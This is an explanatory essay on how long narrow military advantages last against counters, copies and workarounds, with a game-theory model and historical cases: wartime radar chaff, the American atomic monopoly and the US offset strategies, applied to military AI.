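# How Narrow Military AI Advantages Are Countered, Copied and Circumvented

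## What a narrow military advantage is and the three ways it is lost

A state has a narrow military advantage when it can do one kind of military task much better than any rival. The atomic bomb gave the United States such an advantage in 1945, and several states now seek similar ones in artificial intelligence. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, AI-supported command systems and cheap, partly autonomous drones are already reshaping the fighting in Ukraine and the Middle East. American officials want to move even faster because they believe that whoever fields these tools first will keep an edge.

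How long this kind of advantage lasts is an old question in strategy. Some rivals find a way to counter the new weapon, others build their own, and others fight in a way that makes it irrelevant.

### Four terms

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines *narrow AI* as a system designed for a single task or a few very similar ones, such as playing chess, and contrasts it with general-purpose AI. A military example is software that takes over the steering of a drone for the last stretch of its flight and keeps it aimed at a tank. A general-purpose model that an army confines to one job, such as finding flaws in software, is also a narrow tool for the purposes of military competition.

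A *first-mover advantage* is the benefit a state gains from fielding a capability before its rivals do. Britain had one in 1906 with HMS Dreadnought, a battleship that outclassed every other ship afloat. But the new ships were so superior that older fleets lost much of their value, and Britain had a great many older ships. *The Diffusion of Military Power* (Horowitz, 2010) argues that this helped Germany gain on Britain after an initial period of inferiority, because Germany had no large outdated fleet to rebuild or abandon.

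A *decisive strategic advantage* is a far larger lead, one that lets its holder impose its will on all rivals. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes it as superiority sufficient for military and economic dominance over the rest of the world. What counts as decisive depends on the era. The entry *Decisive strategic advantage* on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, says that a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it.

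The Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men brought down states of millions, is a favourite example of decisive military superiority, but it is contested. In Katja Grace's online reading group *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one participant objected that the Spaniards owed much to the diseases they carried, and another that local rebels joined them in large numbers. The participant who had proposed the example replied that the Spaniards succeeded twice, which makes luck a poor explanation. That is fair, but if the best example of decisive superiority needs epidemics and local allies, better weapons alone have seldom been enough.

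The *window* is the time from a capability's first effective use until a counter, a copy or a way around it removes most of its effect. British bombers first dropped radar-blinding foil over Hamburg in late July 1943. By the end of August their losses had risen back to near their earlier level, so the window was about five weeks.

### Counter, copy, circumvent

To counter a weapon, an opponent doesn't need to be able to build it, but does have to understand it well enough to find a weakness and then get a remedy to its own troops. The American strategist Edward Luttwak thinks technical leads normally end this way. *The Logic of War and Peace* (Hood, 2020), a review of Luttwak's main book, summarises his reasoning. New equipment gives an advantage only briefly, because opponents find its vulnerabilities. The first side then answers the countermeasure, and the contest continues. Unremarkable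 equipment stays modestly useful for longer, presumably because nobody bothers to counter it.

Two of the points Hood draws from Luttwak apply directly to narrow AI. The first is that highly specialised weapons cope badly with broad countermeasures, because an opponent only has to disrupt the one thing they do. The second is that a force that buys a single expensive design to save money ends up with the same weakness everywhere. Software makes this problem worse, because every copy of a program has the same flaws. However, Luttwak's theory that success tends to turn into its opposite can be made to fit almost any outcome after the fact, so it needs to be checked against cases with dates.

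Copying an advantage requires more than countering it. The opponent needs the knowledge, the money and an organisation able to change the way it fights, a combination that Horowitz calls adoption capacity. Few navies have had all three for the aircraft carrier. Most states chose to counter carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles instead, and left carrier warfare to the Americans. A weapon that is nearly impossible to copy can therefore still lose much of its effect to counters.

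Circumvention means avoiding the superior capability by fighting where or how it matters little. It requires no technical insight into the weapon. The opponent needs another place or way to fight and the willingness to accept the disadvantages of fighting that way. Luttwak (2002), in a talk on *Strategy*, imagined a "really magical antitank weapon" that no countermeasure could defeat. He said its effect would be no more tanks. The weapon would still work, but it would have no targets.

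Nuclear weapons come close to a real example of circumvention. In his earlier lectures, also titled *Strategy* (1989), Luttwak described private soldiers in Vietnam or Afghanistan fighting rifles with rifles while their own countries' nuclear weapons were too powerful to be useful. Specialisation was a drawback here too, since the US Strategic Air Command had prepared so exclusively for nuclear bombing that it had to modify its aircraft and training before it could bomb Indochina with ordinary explosives. Luttwak does not think circumvention explains why the superpowers rebuilt their conventional forces after the 1950s, and he generally distrusts single causes. The example shows only that an opponent could fight at a level where the stronger weapon did not matter.

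### Three clocks

Each of these responses takes its own time, so the question "how long did the advantage last?" can have three answers for one weapon. The radar-blinding foil of 1943 is a good case because the dates and losses are known. (Its British code name was Window, which has nothing to do with the term defined above.)

The foil was metal strips cut to resonate with German radar and reflect its signal, so operators on the ground saw a mass of echoes and could not tell which were aircraft. The British had the idea well before they used it. The article *Chaff (countermeasure)* reports that the government's scientific adviser, Professor Lindemann, warned that the Luftwaffe would quickly copy the foil and use it against British cities, and that such worries kept it out of use until July 1943. The planners did not realise that the Germans already knew the principle they would need to copy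 it.

Over Hamburg, the metallised strips confused the radars that guided night fighters and those that aimed the guns, according to a Bomber Command account in Spartacus Educational's *Metallised Strips*. The History Learning Site puts British losses at 12 bombers, or 1.5% of the force, compared with the roughly 6% the British could have expected.

German fighter crews then found a way to do without the guidance. In a method called Wild Boar, they flew to the burning city and picked out the bombers by eye against the light. *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After*, an official history from the Government of Canada, quotes the radar operator of one crew that fought over Berlin in late August: "Radar had nothing to do with our success that night." On 31 August German aircraft also dropped parachute flares so that fighters without radar could see their targets. The British lost 47 of 622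 aircraft that night, or 7.6%. Three nights later they sent almost only Lancasters, their best heavy bombers, and lost 6.3%, still too many for a sustained campaign.

Berlin was deeper inside Germany and better defended than Hamburg, so the raids are not directly comparable. Seventeen of the 47 lost aircraft were Stirlings, a type no longer fit for such distances. But without the Stirlings, the loss rate on 31 August was still about 5.8%, close to what the British had expected before they had the foil.

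The foil still worked against radar, and the bombers that suffered most that same night were stragglers outside its cover. Circumventing it had taken about five weeks, and there was still no full counter, which would have been radar that could detect aircraft through the strips. Anyone who measured only the foil's effect on radar would have missed how briefly it reduced bomber losses.

### A worked example: adding dynamite

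A variant of rock-paper-scissors can illustrate this with rough numbers. One player has a fourth move, dynamite, which beats rock and paper but loses to scissors. A win scores +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The player with dynamite then scores as follows.

| Holder plays | against rock | against paper | against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 |
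| Dynamite | +1 | +1 | −1 |

Suppose first that the opponent has not noticed the new move and keeps playing the three old ones equally often. Dynamite wins two rounds in three and loses the other, for an average score of (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = 1/3 per round.

An opponent who does notice will play more scissors. If it played only scissors, the holder would switch to rock, so its best mixture is rock 2/9, paper 3/9 and scissors 4/9. Against this mixture, dynamite averages 2/9 + 3/9 − 4/9 = 1/9, rock averages 4/9 − 3/9 = 1/9, and scissors averages 3/9 − 2/9 = 1/9. Paper loses on average, so the holder cannot average more than 1/9 whatever it plays.

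If the opponent gets dynamite too, paper drops out of the game, because dynamite does at least as well against everything. The remaining moves form a new circle in which dynamite beats rock, rock beats scissors and scissors beats dynamite, so the advantage falls to zero. Over ninety rounds, the same invention is worth thirty points against an opponent who has not adapted, ten against one who has, and nothing against one who has copied it. The counter removes two thirds of the gain, which closes the window by the definition above, but the remaining third lasts for as long as the opponent cannot copy the invention.

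The game comes from *Rock, Paper, Scissors, ... Dynamite* by Andrew Lohn (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Lohn finds that when both players use their best mix of moves, being the only one with dynamite raises a player's chance of winning from 50% to 55.6%. The holder should play dynamite in only a third of the rounds, and should play rock in four ninths of them, up from a third, because the threat of dynamite pushes the opponent toward scissors. How often a force uses its best weapon is therefore a poor measure of the weapon's value.

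Lohn also tries larger games, where dynamite is worth less. In a seven-move version, dynamite that beats three of the opponent's moves and loses to one is worth only 1/35 per round. In very large games, its value falls roughly with the square of the number of opposing moves it cannot beat. The new weapon is therefore worth little against an opponent with many other options, which is the closest the model comes to circumvention.

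A copy does not have to match the original to be effective, provided it works against what the original depends on. Lohn gives the weaker player in the seven-move game a lesser dynamite, which beats two moves while the leader's beats three. One of those two is always the leader's only move that beats the opponent's counter to the stronger dynamite. If the leader's dynamite can replace the second move, the leader's edge shrinks from 1/35 to 1/45. If it cannot, the weaker player comes out ahead by 1/56 per round.

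Finally, Lohn considers dynamite that beats everything. If only one player has it, that player wins every round, which is the game's version of a decisive strategic advantage. If both players have it, every round is a draw. The model is an illustration, and Lohn says that a low value in the game does not prove that a real technology is worth little. Wars are not repeated rounds at equal stakes, and a side that collects its 1/3 payoff for a few weeks may win before the opponent has changed its play at all.

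### The sceptical claim, and two reasons to doubt it

Sceptics argue that a narrow lead in AI will give its holder a useful but temporary edge, which rivals will counter, copy or get around long before it becomes lasting dominance. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point questions the assumption that breakthroughs in American laboratories become durable, exclusive military advantages. An article from the US Army War College warns of "shrinking windows of superiority" if adversaries develop countermeasures faster than the United States does.

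The opposing view rests on two arguments. The first is that states behind in AI might be unable to build countermeasures in time, as AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* suggests for defences against a nuclear first strike. In the game, the holder would keep earning 1/3 because the opponent never plays scissors more often.

The other is self-reinforcement. If AI does the research that produces better AI, a small lead could grow until nobody can catch up. This mechanism is central to what Amadori and colleagues call the dominance doctrine. The AI company Anthropic likewise writes of an opportunity to "lock in" a lead over China. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) frames the same dispute in economic terms, contrasting early leads that erode as rivals invest and imitate with leads that reinforce themselves. In the game, each win would let the winner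 make stronger dynamite for the next round.

Both arguments have mostly been about AI far more general than a targeting program or a drone's guidance software. Narrow programs like these do not design their own successors, so a lead in narrow AI would have to reinforce itself in some other way, such as through the data each mission brings back or the money and engineers that success attracts.

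## The American atomic monopoly, 1945-1949

The United States exploded the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, in the Trinity test in New Mexico, and dropped two more on Japan the following month. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. The American monopoly lasted four years and three weeks, counted from the bombing of Hiroshima.

During those years the Soviet Union responded in all three ways described above. It worked on a copy of the American bomb, strengthened its air defences against American bombers, and kept a large army in central Europe, where atomic bombs were hard to use.

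### How the Soviet Union copied the bomb

The Soviet atomic project was small during the war. It became a crash programme on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, when Stalin signed a decree putting his security chief, Lavrenti Beria, in charge, according to Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*.

Spies gave the Soviet project a bomb design. The best known was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked at the American bomb laboratory in Los Alamos. The first Soviet bomb roughly followed the design of the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki. American scientists had also published an account of their methods. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) points out that after Hiroshima, Soviet scientists had the great advantage of knowing for certain that a bomb would work.

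But spies could not supply the plutonium. To make it, a state must mine uranium, refine it into very pure metal, run the metal in a reactor and then separate out the small amount of plutonium that forms. The Americans and British tried to block the first step by buying up high-grade uranium ore around the world and restricting exports of equipment for processing it. American ore could be half uranium or more, while Soviet ore was often only 1 to 2%.

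The blockade made the work harder but didn't stop it. The Soviet Union had usable uranium deposits in the Urals, took ore from Czechoslovakia, and brought in German specialists who had refined uranium during the war. Even so, the first Soviet test came twenty months after the deadline the government had set in 1946.

### What American intelligence expected

In October 1946 American analysts thought the Soviet Union would probably have a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they considered mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest possible one. They repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test. Steury remarks that the projections had become "more precise but less accurate". Even a worst-case calculation from June 1947 gave January 1950 as the absolute lower limit, four months after the test took place.

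The analysts had good evidence that they were wrong. In January 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month. The United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium can be used to extract uranium metal from ore, and nobody could think of another use for so much of it in such a pure form. The shipments implied up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, enough for a serious plutonium programme.

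The analysts worked this out but set it aside because pre-war geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union did not have much uranium. They gave the expected shortage more weight than the evidence that the Soviet Union had found a way around it. They also based their estimate of the Soviet timetable on the American project.

The United States detected the first Soviet atomic test quickly. On 9 September 1949, the head of the CIA sent President Truman a memo about unusual radioactivity over the North Pacific. The National Security Archive later published the memo.

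### Few bombs and few bombers

For most of the monopoly, the United States had very few bombs. The American figures below come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, and the Soviet ones are estimates from the CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*.

| Year | American stockpile | Soviet stockpile (estimate) |
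|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |
| 1951 | 438 | 25 |
| 1952 | 841 | 50 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 120 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 200 |
| 1958 | 7,345 | 869 |
| 1961 | 22,229 | 2,471 |

Some histories use higher American numbers. NRDC's *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002*, for example, lists 110 for 1948 and 369 for 1950.

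Even these few bombs were not ready to use. A memo in the *Correspondence (“Top Secret”) of the Manhattan Engineer District, 1942-1946* warned soon after the war that the weapon was not "just another bomb". It was very expensive, unsuited to mass production, and hard to store, ship and assemble. Highly trained technicians had to assemble each one by hand, and in 1946 the armed forces had no teams to do it, according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002). The first design suited to routine production entered the stockpile in March 1949, five months before the Soviet test.

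Aircraft that could carry atomic bombs were also scarce. An ordinary B-29 bomber needed structural changes to carry one, and Jacob Battle, writing in a West Point student journal, counts only 22 suitable B-29s in 1947. The Strategic Air Command, which was supposed to drop the bombs, did not have custody of them.

Because of secrecy, the officers who wrote the first war plans did not know how many bombs existed. They assumed there were plenty when there were nine, according to *The Early War Plans* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. They also expected to lose up to 35% of the attacking bombers. At that rate, with one bomb per aircraft, about six of the nine bombs would have reached their targets.

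Military planners thought the United States needed about 400 bombs to defeat the Soviet Union, but it never had even half that many during its monopoly. When Truman learned the true size of the stockpile in 1947, he "looked grim and gray", according to someone in the room. The stockpile passed 400 bombs only in 1951, two years after the monopoly ended.

More bombs might not have settled a war either. In May 1949 a military committee studying an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities found that it would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry but would not break the population's will, and might even strengthen it (Gentile, 2000, *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*). The war plan approved that December assumed that the Western allies would lose most of Western Europe and have to fight their way back, much as they had in 1944. Holloway finds that Soviet planners expected a very similar war.

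### What the monopoly bought

American officials hoped that the bomb would make the Soviet Union more willing to compromise, but at the first opportunity it had roughly the opposite effect. When foreign ministers met in London in September 1945, Soviet negotiators took a hard line on the post-war settlement. Stalin feared that any concession would look weak and invite more pressure, and he called his policy "tenacity and steadfastness".

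The United States also could not turn its lead into an agreement to stop others from building the bomb. In 1946 its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international body should control atomic energy, but the negotiations failed. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, the Soviet government saw the Baruch Plan as an obstacle to its own bomb and suspected that the Americans would find a way to keep theirs.

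The Soviet Union kept several million troops in Eastern Europe throughout the monopoly, according to the History News Network. The bomb gave the United States no practical way to remove them without a war it did not want.

The Berlin blockade was the most direct test of the atomic monopoly. In June 1948 Soviet forces cut the land routes to the western half of the city, which lay deep inside their occupation zone. Truman sent B-29s to Europe in July as a signal, although these aircraft had not been modified to carry atomic bombs. American and British aircraft supplied the city for almost a year, until the Soviet Union lifted the blockade without having driven the Western powers out. The airlift explains this outcome at least as well as atomic pressure does.

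Avey (2019) argues in *Tempting Fate* that a state without the bomb might take such a risk because using nuclear weapons can destroy what the user wants to keep, alienate allies and widen the war. The state can therefore challenge a nuclear power as long as it doesn't pose enough of a threat to make nuclear use worth those consequences. The stronger its conventional forces, the greater the threat it poses and the more careful it has to be. This fits Berlin fairly well, since Soviet forces limited their challenge to blocking roads and railways and did not shoot down the transport planes.

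Avey counts sixteen wars between nuclear and non-nuclear states from 1945 to 2010, compared with nineteen between states that both lacked nuclear weapons. These counts show that a nuclear monopoly often fails to prevent war, but not how many wars it prevented or kept small.

The monopoly's clearest benefit was probably that it made the United States more confident. Holloway thinks the bomb made the United States more willing to promise to defend Western Europe, which it did in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949. He also thinks it made Soviet leaders both more cautious and less willing to compromise. But few people on either side expected a major war soon, so it's hard to say how much of the Soviet caution was due to the bomb.

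### Why the United States did not attack first

Some American officers and officials argued for preventive war, meaning an attack on the Soviet Union before it could strike the United States. They reasoned that if the American atomic lead was going to disappear, the logical time to use it was before then.

In December 1947 a board that had evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini Atoll concluded that offence would be the only generally effective defence against atomic attack. It recommended that the United States change what it counted as aggression so that it could strike an enemy who was preparing to attack. The report reached President Truman with these paragraphs marked for his attention by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, who left the decision to him.

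Others argued for preventive war in public, mostly after the monopoly had ended. In August 1950 Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Soon afterwards General Orvil Anderson, head of the Air War College, recommended preventive war in an interview, and the Air Force chief of staff removed him from his post.

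TIME's *Background For War* (1950) set out the advocates' argument that America's effective superiority would never be greater than it was then, even if the United States kept building more bombs than the Soviet Union. They reasoned that a couple of hundred Soviet bombs could wreck American industry, after which an American lead in numbers would matter little. The magazine reported that most military men thought the Soviet Union might soon have that many, but by the estimates in the table, it took until 1955.

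Truman rejected preventive war. "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace," he wrote in his memoirs. Gentile warns against reading too much into such recollections, because Truman was describing the late 1940s in terms of a theory of deterrence that developed later. Planners at the time were thinking about how to win a war as well as how to deter one. Gentile argues that preventive war never became policy because Americans were strongly attached to the ideal of not striking first, and because nobody could say clearly what would justify an attack. It was unclear, for example, whether it was enough that the Soviet Union had built a bomb or that its leaders predicted the defeat of capitalism.

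An attack during the monopoly was also militarily unattractive because, on the planners' own figures, it would have started a long war and probably lost Western Europe at the outset. The case for striking first was strongest when the United States had too few bombs to act on it. President Eisenhower had far more bombs but still rejected preventive war in 1954, for reasons he called "moral and political and everything else".

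### The hydrogen bomb and the lead that remained

Truman responded to the Soviet test by announcing in January 1950 that the United States would develop the hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic explosion to ignite a much larger fusion reaction. His scientific advisers had recommended against it. The first full test, on 1 November 1952, yielded 10 megatons. A device tested in 1954 reached 15 megatons, more than a thousand times the power of the Hiroshima bomb.

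How long this second lead lasted depends on what counts as a copy. The Soviet Union tested an intermediate type of hydrogen bomb in August 1953, "a scant nine months" after the American test, according to CIA historians quoted in the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. It first tested the full two-stage design on 22 November 1955, three years after the Americans. Three years is the fairer figure for the design, but the gap between usable weapons was smaller, because the 1955 bomb was dropped from an aircraft while the American device of 1952 was a ground experiment that could not be used as a weapon.

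The American lead in numbers lasted much longer. In the table, the ratio falls from about 60 to 1 in 1950 to 9 to 1 in 1961, but the difference grows from fewer than 300 weapons to almost 20,000. The United States also had far better means of delivering its weapons. It had more long-range bombers and had bases close to the Soviet Union, which had none near America. In 1950 Soviet bombers could reach the United States only on one-way missions. In 1962 the United States had 347 long-range missiles on land and at sea, to the Soviet Union's 108.

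Historians disagree about whether this superiority had any value. In *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, Norris (2013) argues that the Soviet Union eventually matched every American technical advance, and that the United States could neither keep its superiority nor use it. On this view, the belief that better weapons would bring security mostly drove the arms race.

Other scholars think it did matter. Avey himself stresses the limits of nuclear monopoly, but he reports that the historian Marc Trachtenberg and the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press all found that American superiority brought significant benefits in early Cold War crises. Soviet behaviour gives this view some support. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev threatened to force the Western powers out of Berlin in 1958 and again in 1961, and backed down both times. In 1962 he sent missiles to Cuba,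 and Holloway thinks an important aim was to improve the Soviet Union's strategic position. Khrushchev would have had less reason to take that risk if he had thought the American lead was meaningless.

The American nuclear lead did not make war acceptable to American leaders. By the mid-1950s leaders on both sides understood that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe, and each side knew that the other understood this. An American first strike might have destroyed much of the Soviet force, but American planners did not believe they could escape retaliation. Eisenhower still built his defence policy on the threat of nuclear retaliation, which was cheaper than a large army and became the basis of the first American offset strategy.

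The two readings partly concern different periods. The monopoly, which ended in 1949, brought few visible concessions. The nuclear superiority that followed lasted into the 1960s and probably strengthened the American position in some crises, but it never allowed the United States to impose its will on the Soviet Union.

### Why so few states followed

Other states took longer to build the bomb, and knowledge was not the main obstacle. British scientists had worked on the American project from 1943, but the United States ended cooperation after the war, and Britain did not test a bomb until October 1952. France decided in 1952 to build two reactors suited to making plutonium and tested its first bomb in February 1960. A shortage of plutonium limited even the Soviet Union after its first test. It did not have enough for a second bomb until November 1949, or for a third until the end of December.

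The physics of nuclear fission has been in textbooks for most of a century, but only nine states have nuclear weapons. The Modern War Institute essay on AI advantages attributes this to suppliers' ability to deny other states enriched uranium and precision manufacturing equipment. This can't be the whole explanation, since Germany and Japan could have built the bomb after the war and chose not to. The attempt to withhold uranium also failed against the Soviet Union, which had a vast territory to search for ore and was prepared to use very poor ore. Control of the material has been a much stronger barrier against states with fewer resources. The essay argues that no equally strong barrier protects a lead in AI, because the chips AI requires are commercial products sold around the world in growing numbers.

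## How long the American offset strategies held, 1953-2018

An offset strategy is an American plan to make up for an opponent's larger numbers with superior technology. The United States has announced or pursued three. The first relied on nuclear weapons, the second on precision weapons linked to sensors and computer networks, and the third on robotics and AI.

### Nuclear weapons against larger armies

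Eisenhower, who took office in 1953, based the first offset on the threat of nuclear retaliation, so that the United States would not have to match the Soviet army in Europe soldier for soldier. The threat was believable as long as the Soviet Union had few ways to hit American cities in return. Long-range missiles could change that, because the United States had no way to stop them.

Soviet intercontinental missiles came more slowly than many Americans feared. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and some forecasts put the Soviet arsenal at 200 or more intercontinental missiles. In 1961 the Soviet Union had four, according to The Washington Post's *Decoupling the U.S. from China would backfire*. The defence analyst Barry Watts (2013) writes in *The Evolution of Precision Strike* that the Soviet Union had reached parity with the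 United States in intercontinental nuclear arms by the early 1970s.

The first offset held for a little under twenty years if we count until the Soviet Union reached nuclear parity. That is probably too long, because a president deciding whether to risk New York for the sake of Hamburg cares how many missiles would get through, and a few dozen are enough to make the American nuclear threat doubtful. The Soviet Union had passed that number by 1962. But the threat never became worthless. As late as 1986, NATO was looking for ways to avoid an early decision to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union attacked, so its defence evidently still depended on them.

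As the nuclear balance evened out, conventional forces became more important again, and the United States needed another offset. From the late 1960s the Soviet Union invested heavily in tanks, armoured vehicles and tactical aircraft. By the late 1970s its senior commander, Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, believed that the threat of a NATO attack had greatly diminished.

### How sensor, network and weapon work together

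Harold Brown, the defense secretary in the late 1970s, wanted to beat quantity with quality in conventional arms. Air & Space Forces Magazine lists the elements of this approach as digital microelectronics, new sensors, precision, networks and stealth.

Accurate bombs already existed. Between February 1972 and February 1973, the US Air Force used nearly 10,500 laser-guided bombs in Southeast Asia, and almost half were direct hits. But the aircrew had to see the target to point a laser at it, so the bombs were no help against columns of Soviet tanks far behind the front, which would have moved by the time anyone found them and reported their position.

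In 1975 a Pentagon study concluded that conventional weapons that landed almost exactly on target could replace nuclear ones in many situations. The study led to Assault Breaker, a programme that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began in 1978. An airborne radar would pick out vehicles moving deep behind enemy lines. A command network would turn the radar data into target positions and send them to a missile unit within minutes. The unit would fire a missile that could fly up to about 120 kilometres and release small guided munitions over the vehicles. By December 1982, tests in New Mexico had shown that the idea was feasible.

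A calculation by Watts shows why the weapon is useless without a sensor and a network. A ballistic missile needs about ten minutes to reach an aircraft carrier 1,000 nautical miles away. At 30 knots, the carrier covers five nautical miles in that time, in a direction the attacker does not know. It could be anywhere in an area of π × 5², or about 79 square nautical miles. Even a missile that can land within ten metres of its aim point will miss unless a sensor keeps tracking the ship and a network passes on its new position.

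### The Gulf War of 1991

These technologies had their first big trial in 1991, when an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. The F-117, a stealth aircraft that is hard for radar to detect, flew 2% of the sorties but struck 40% of the strategic targets, with a recorded hit rate of 80%. A ton of guided munitions typically achieved as much as 12 to 20 tons of unguided ones.

Soviet observers thought they had seen reconnaissance, communications and firepower work as one system for the first time. Watts is more cautious, because targeting worked much as it had in the Second World War. When an F-117 hit a telephone exchange in central Baghdad on the first night, intelligence officers had identified the building, an order had assigned the aircraft to it, and the pilot had found it. American forces had almost no success against Iraq's mobile missile launchers, even when a launch had just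 revealed their position to nearby aircrews.

Guided weapons also made up less than 8% of the munitions in the 1991 air campaign, even though that war made them famous. The American air forces did not complete the change to guided weapons until the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Guided weapons' share was then over 60%, and the number of unguided weapons had fallen from more than 210,000 to under 10,000.

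### The first clock: counters

The search for a counter began before the Gulf War. From the late 1970s, Soviet officers wrote about the "reconnaissance-strike complex", their name for the combination of sensors, automated command and precision munitions. They expected a single shot to have a 60 to 90% chance of destroying its target. Ogarkov wrote in 1984 that new conventional weapons could be at least ten times as destructive as existing ones.

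The Soviet Union understood the American system well, arguably better than the Americans did, but could do little to counter it because it was up to a decade behind in computers and its economy was failing. Mikhail Gorbachev chose to back out of the competition, and the Soviet state collapsed in the same year as the Gulf War.

In 1992 Andrew Krepinevich assessed the new kind of warfare for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, in a paper published ten years later as *The Military-Technical Revolution* (Krepinevich, 2002). He warned that Iraq could have taken many unsophisticated steps to blunt the American advantage, and that other states would learn from its failure. He expected them to use decoys, concealment, tunnels, electronic countermeasures and mobile weapons, and thought some would see nuclear weapons as the best answer.

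Chinese state television reported that China had added 2,500 kilometres of tunnels for its missile forces between 1995 and 2010, doubling the network. Destroying missiles in tunnels takes far more precision weapons than destroying missiles in the open.

Stealth suffered its best-known defeat on 27 March 1999, eight years after the Gulf War, when an air-defence unit in Serbia shot down an F-117 with a missile of a type the Soviet Union had introduced in the early 1960s. The loss proved that stealth aircraft were not invisible, but it did not end the advantage they gave. Enemy fire never brought down another F-117, and NATO kept bombing until Serbian forces agreed to leave Kosovo in June.

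### The second clock: copies

Krepinevich thought France, Russia and China might become full competitors within twenty years. Twenty-one years later, Watts still described long-range precision strike as "a virtual monopoly of the U.S. military".

Watts offers two explanations. The first is that other states had less need for it, since only the United States had worldwide commitments and two long wars to fight after 2001. Russia had the technical ability but lacked the money, although Vladimir Putin promised in 2012 that it would catch up. Britain and France could have done more but would not pay for it. The second is that networks able to find and hit moving targets are extraordinarily hard to build and keep working in combat. Krepinevich had also predicted this, writing that advantages based on one technology "are likely to be ephemeral" and that the skill of joining many systems together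 would be the hardest thing to copy. Stealth aircraft also proved hard to copy, because building them requires so much accumulated engineering experience.

Accurate missiles for use against fixed targets were much easier to obtain, because an attacker needs no network to track a target such as a runway. *The U.S.-China Military Scorecard* (Heginbotham, Nixon and colleagues, 2015), a study by the research organisation RAND, reports that China had only a handful of conventionally armed ballistic missiles in 1996 and about 1,400 by 2015. Their typical miss distance fell from hundreds of metres in the 1990s to as little as five or ten metres. Smaller states and armed groups were also starting to acquire cheaper guided weapons.

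### The third clock: strategic effect

China did not have to copy the whole American system, because the system depended on bases within reach of Chinese missiles. In the four American air campaigns from 1991 to 2003, long-range cruise missiles made up only 3% of about 53,700 guided weapons, and more than 78% were bombs without engines. The main reason was cost. A long-range cruise missile cost almost $1.5 million, while a satellite-guided bomb cost about $27,000.

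An aircraft has to carry such a bomb close to its target. In 2013 the United States had about 2,600 fighters and attack aircraft, and none could reach a target more than 1,000 nautical miles away and return without refuelling. The most common types could barely reach 600. Guam, a major American base, is about 1,500 nautical miles from the Chinese coast. If missiles closed the nearer bases, most of the American arsenal would still work, but far fewer bombs would reach their targets each day. This is much like the lesser dynamite in Lohn's game.

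Heginbotham and colleagues tried to measure the effect by modelling the same conflicts with the forces of 1996, 2003 and 2010 and those projected for 2017. In their model, a fairly small number of accurate missiles could close Kadena, the American air base nearest to the Taiwan Strait, for critical days at the start of a war, and a sustained attack might close it for weeks. The number of American fighters needed to defeat a Chinese air campaign over Taiwan rose by several hundred per cent after 1996. By 2017 American commanders probably could not find enough bases to win such a campaign in seven days, though they might still win a longer one.

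American aircraft carriers were also in more danger. The DF-21D, a Chinese ballistic missile designed to hit ships at sea, attracted the most attention, but in 2013 China had not yet tested the complete system against a moving ship. Heginbotham and colleagues considered submarines a more certain threat. China had two modern diesel submarines in 1996 and 37 in 2015, and the number of chances they would have to attack a carrier rose about tenfold between 1996 and 2010.

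Distance from China mattered a great deal. An air campaign over the Spratly Islands, in the South China Sea about 940 kilometres from the Chinese coast, required roughly half as many American forces as one over Taiwan, about 160 kilometres from the coast. American precision weapons were also improving. In 1996 American attacks could close the Chinese runways facing Taiwan for an average of eight hours, and by 2010 for two to three days. The study describes a "receding frontier of U.S. dominance", with China gaining close to its own coast while the United States would probably still win a long war.

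These models use public information and mostly cover the first three weeks of fighting. The US Air Force paid for the study, which may be a reason to doubt the finding that its bases are in danger. But the study also recommends retiring older fighters sooner, which air forces don't usually welcome.

### A third offset without a window

Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel ordered work on a third offset strategy on 3 September 2014, according to Kantz's *The Third Offset Strategy* (2016). Hagel's deputy, Robert Work, was its main advocate. Work was concerned about "a steady erosion of our technological superiority", Grundman reported in *Pentagon's Offset Strategy Needs A Big Idea*.

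Martinage (2014), in *Toward a New Offset Strategy*, proposed countering the growing missile forces of America's adversaries with American strengths in unmanned systems and automation, long-range and stealthy aircraft, undersea warfare and the integration of complex systems. The proposal implied that rivals had already begun to overcome the second offset.

Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work left the Pentagon in July 2017. The National Defense Strategy of January 2018 still called for investment in autonomy and AI but no longer used the name "third offset". The third offset has no period of advantage to measure, because in those years it did not produce a new class of robotic or AI weapon that the United States had used effectively and its rivals lacked.

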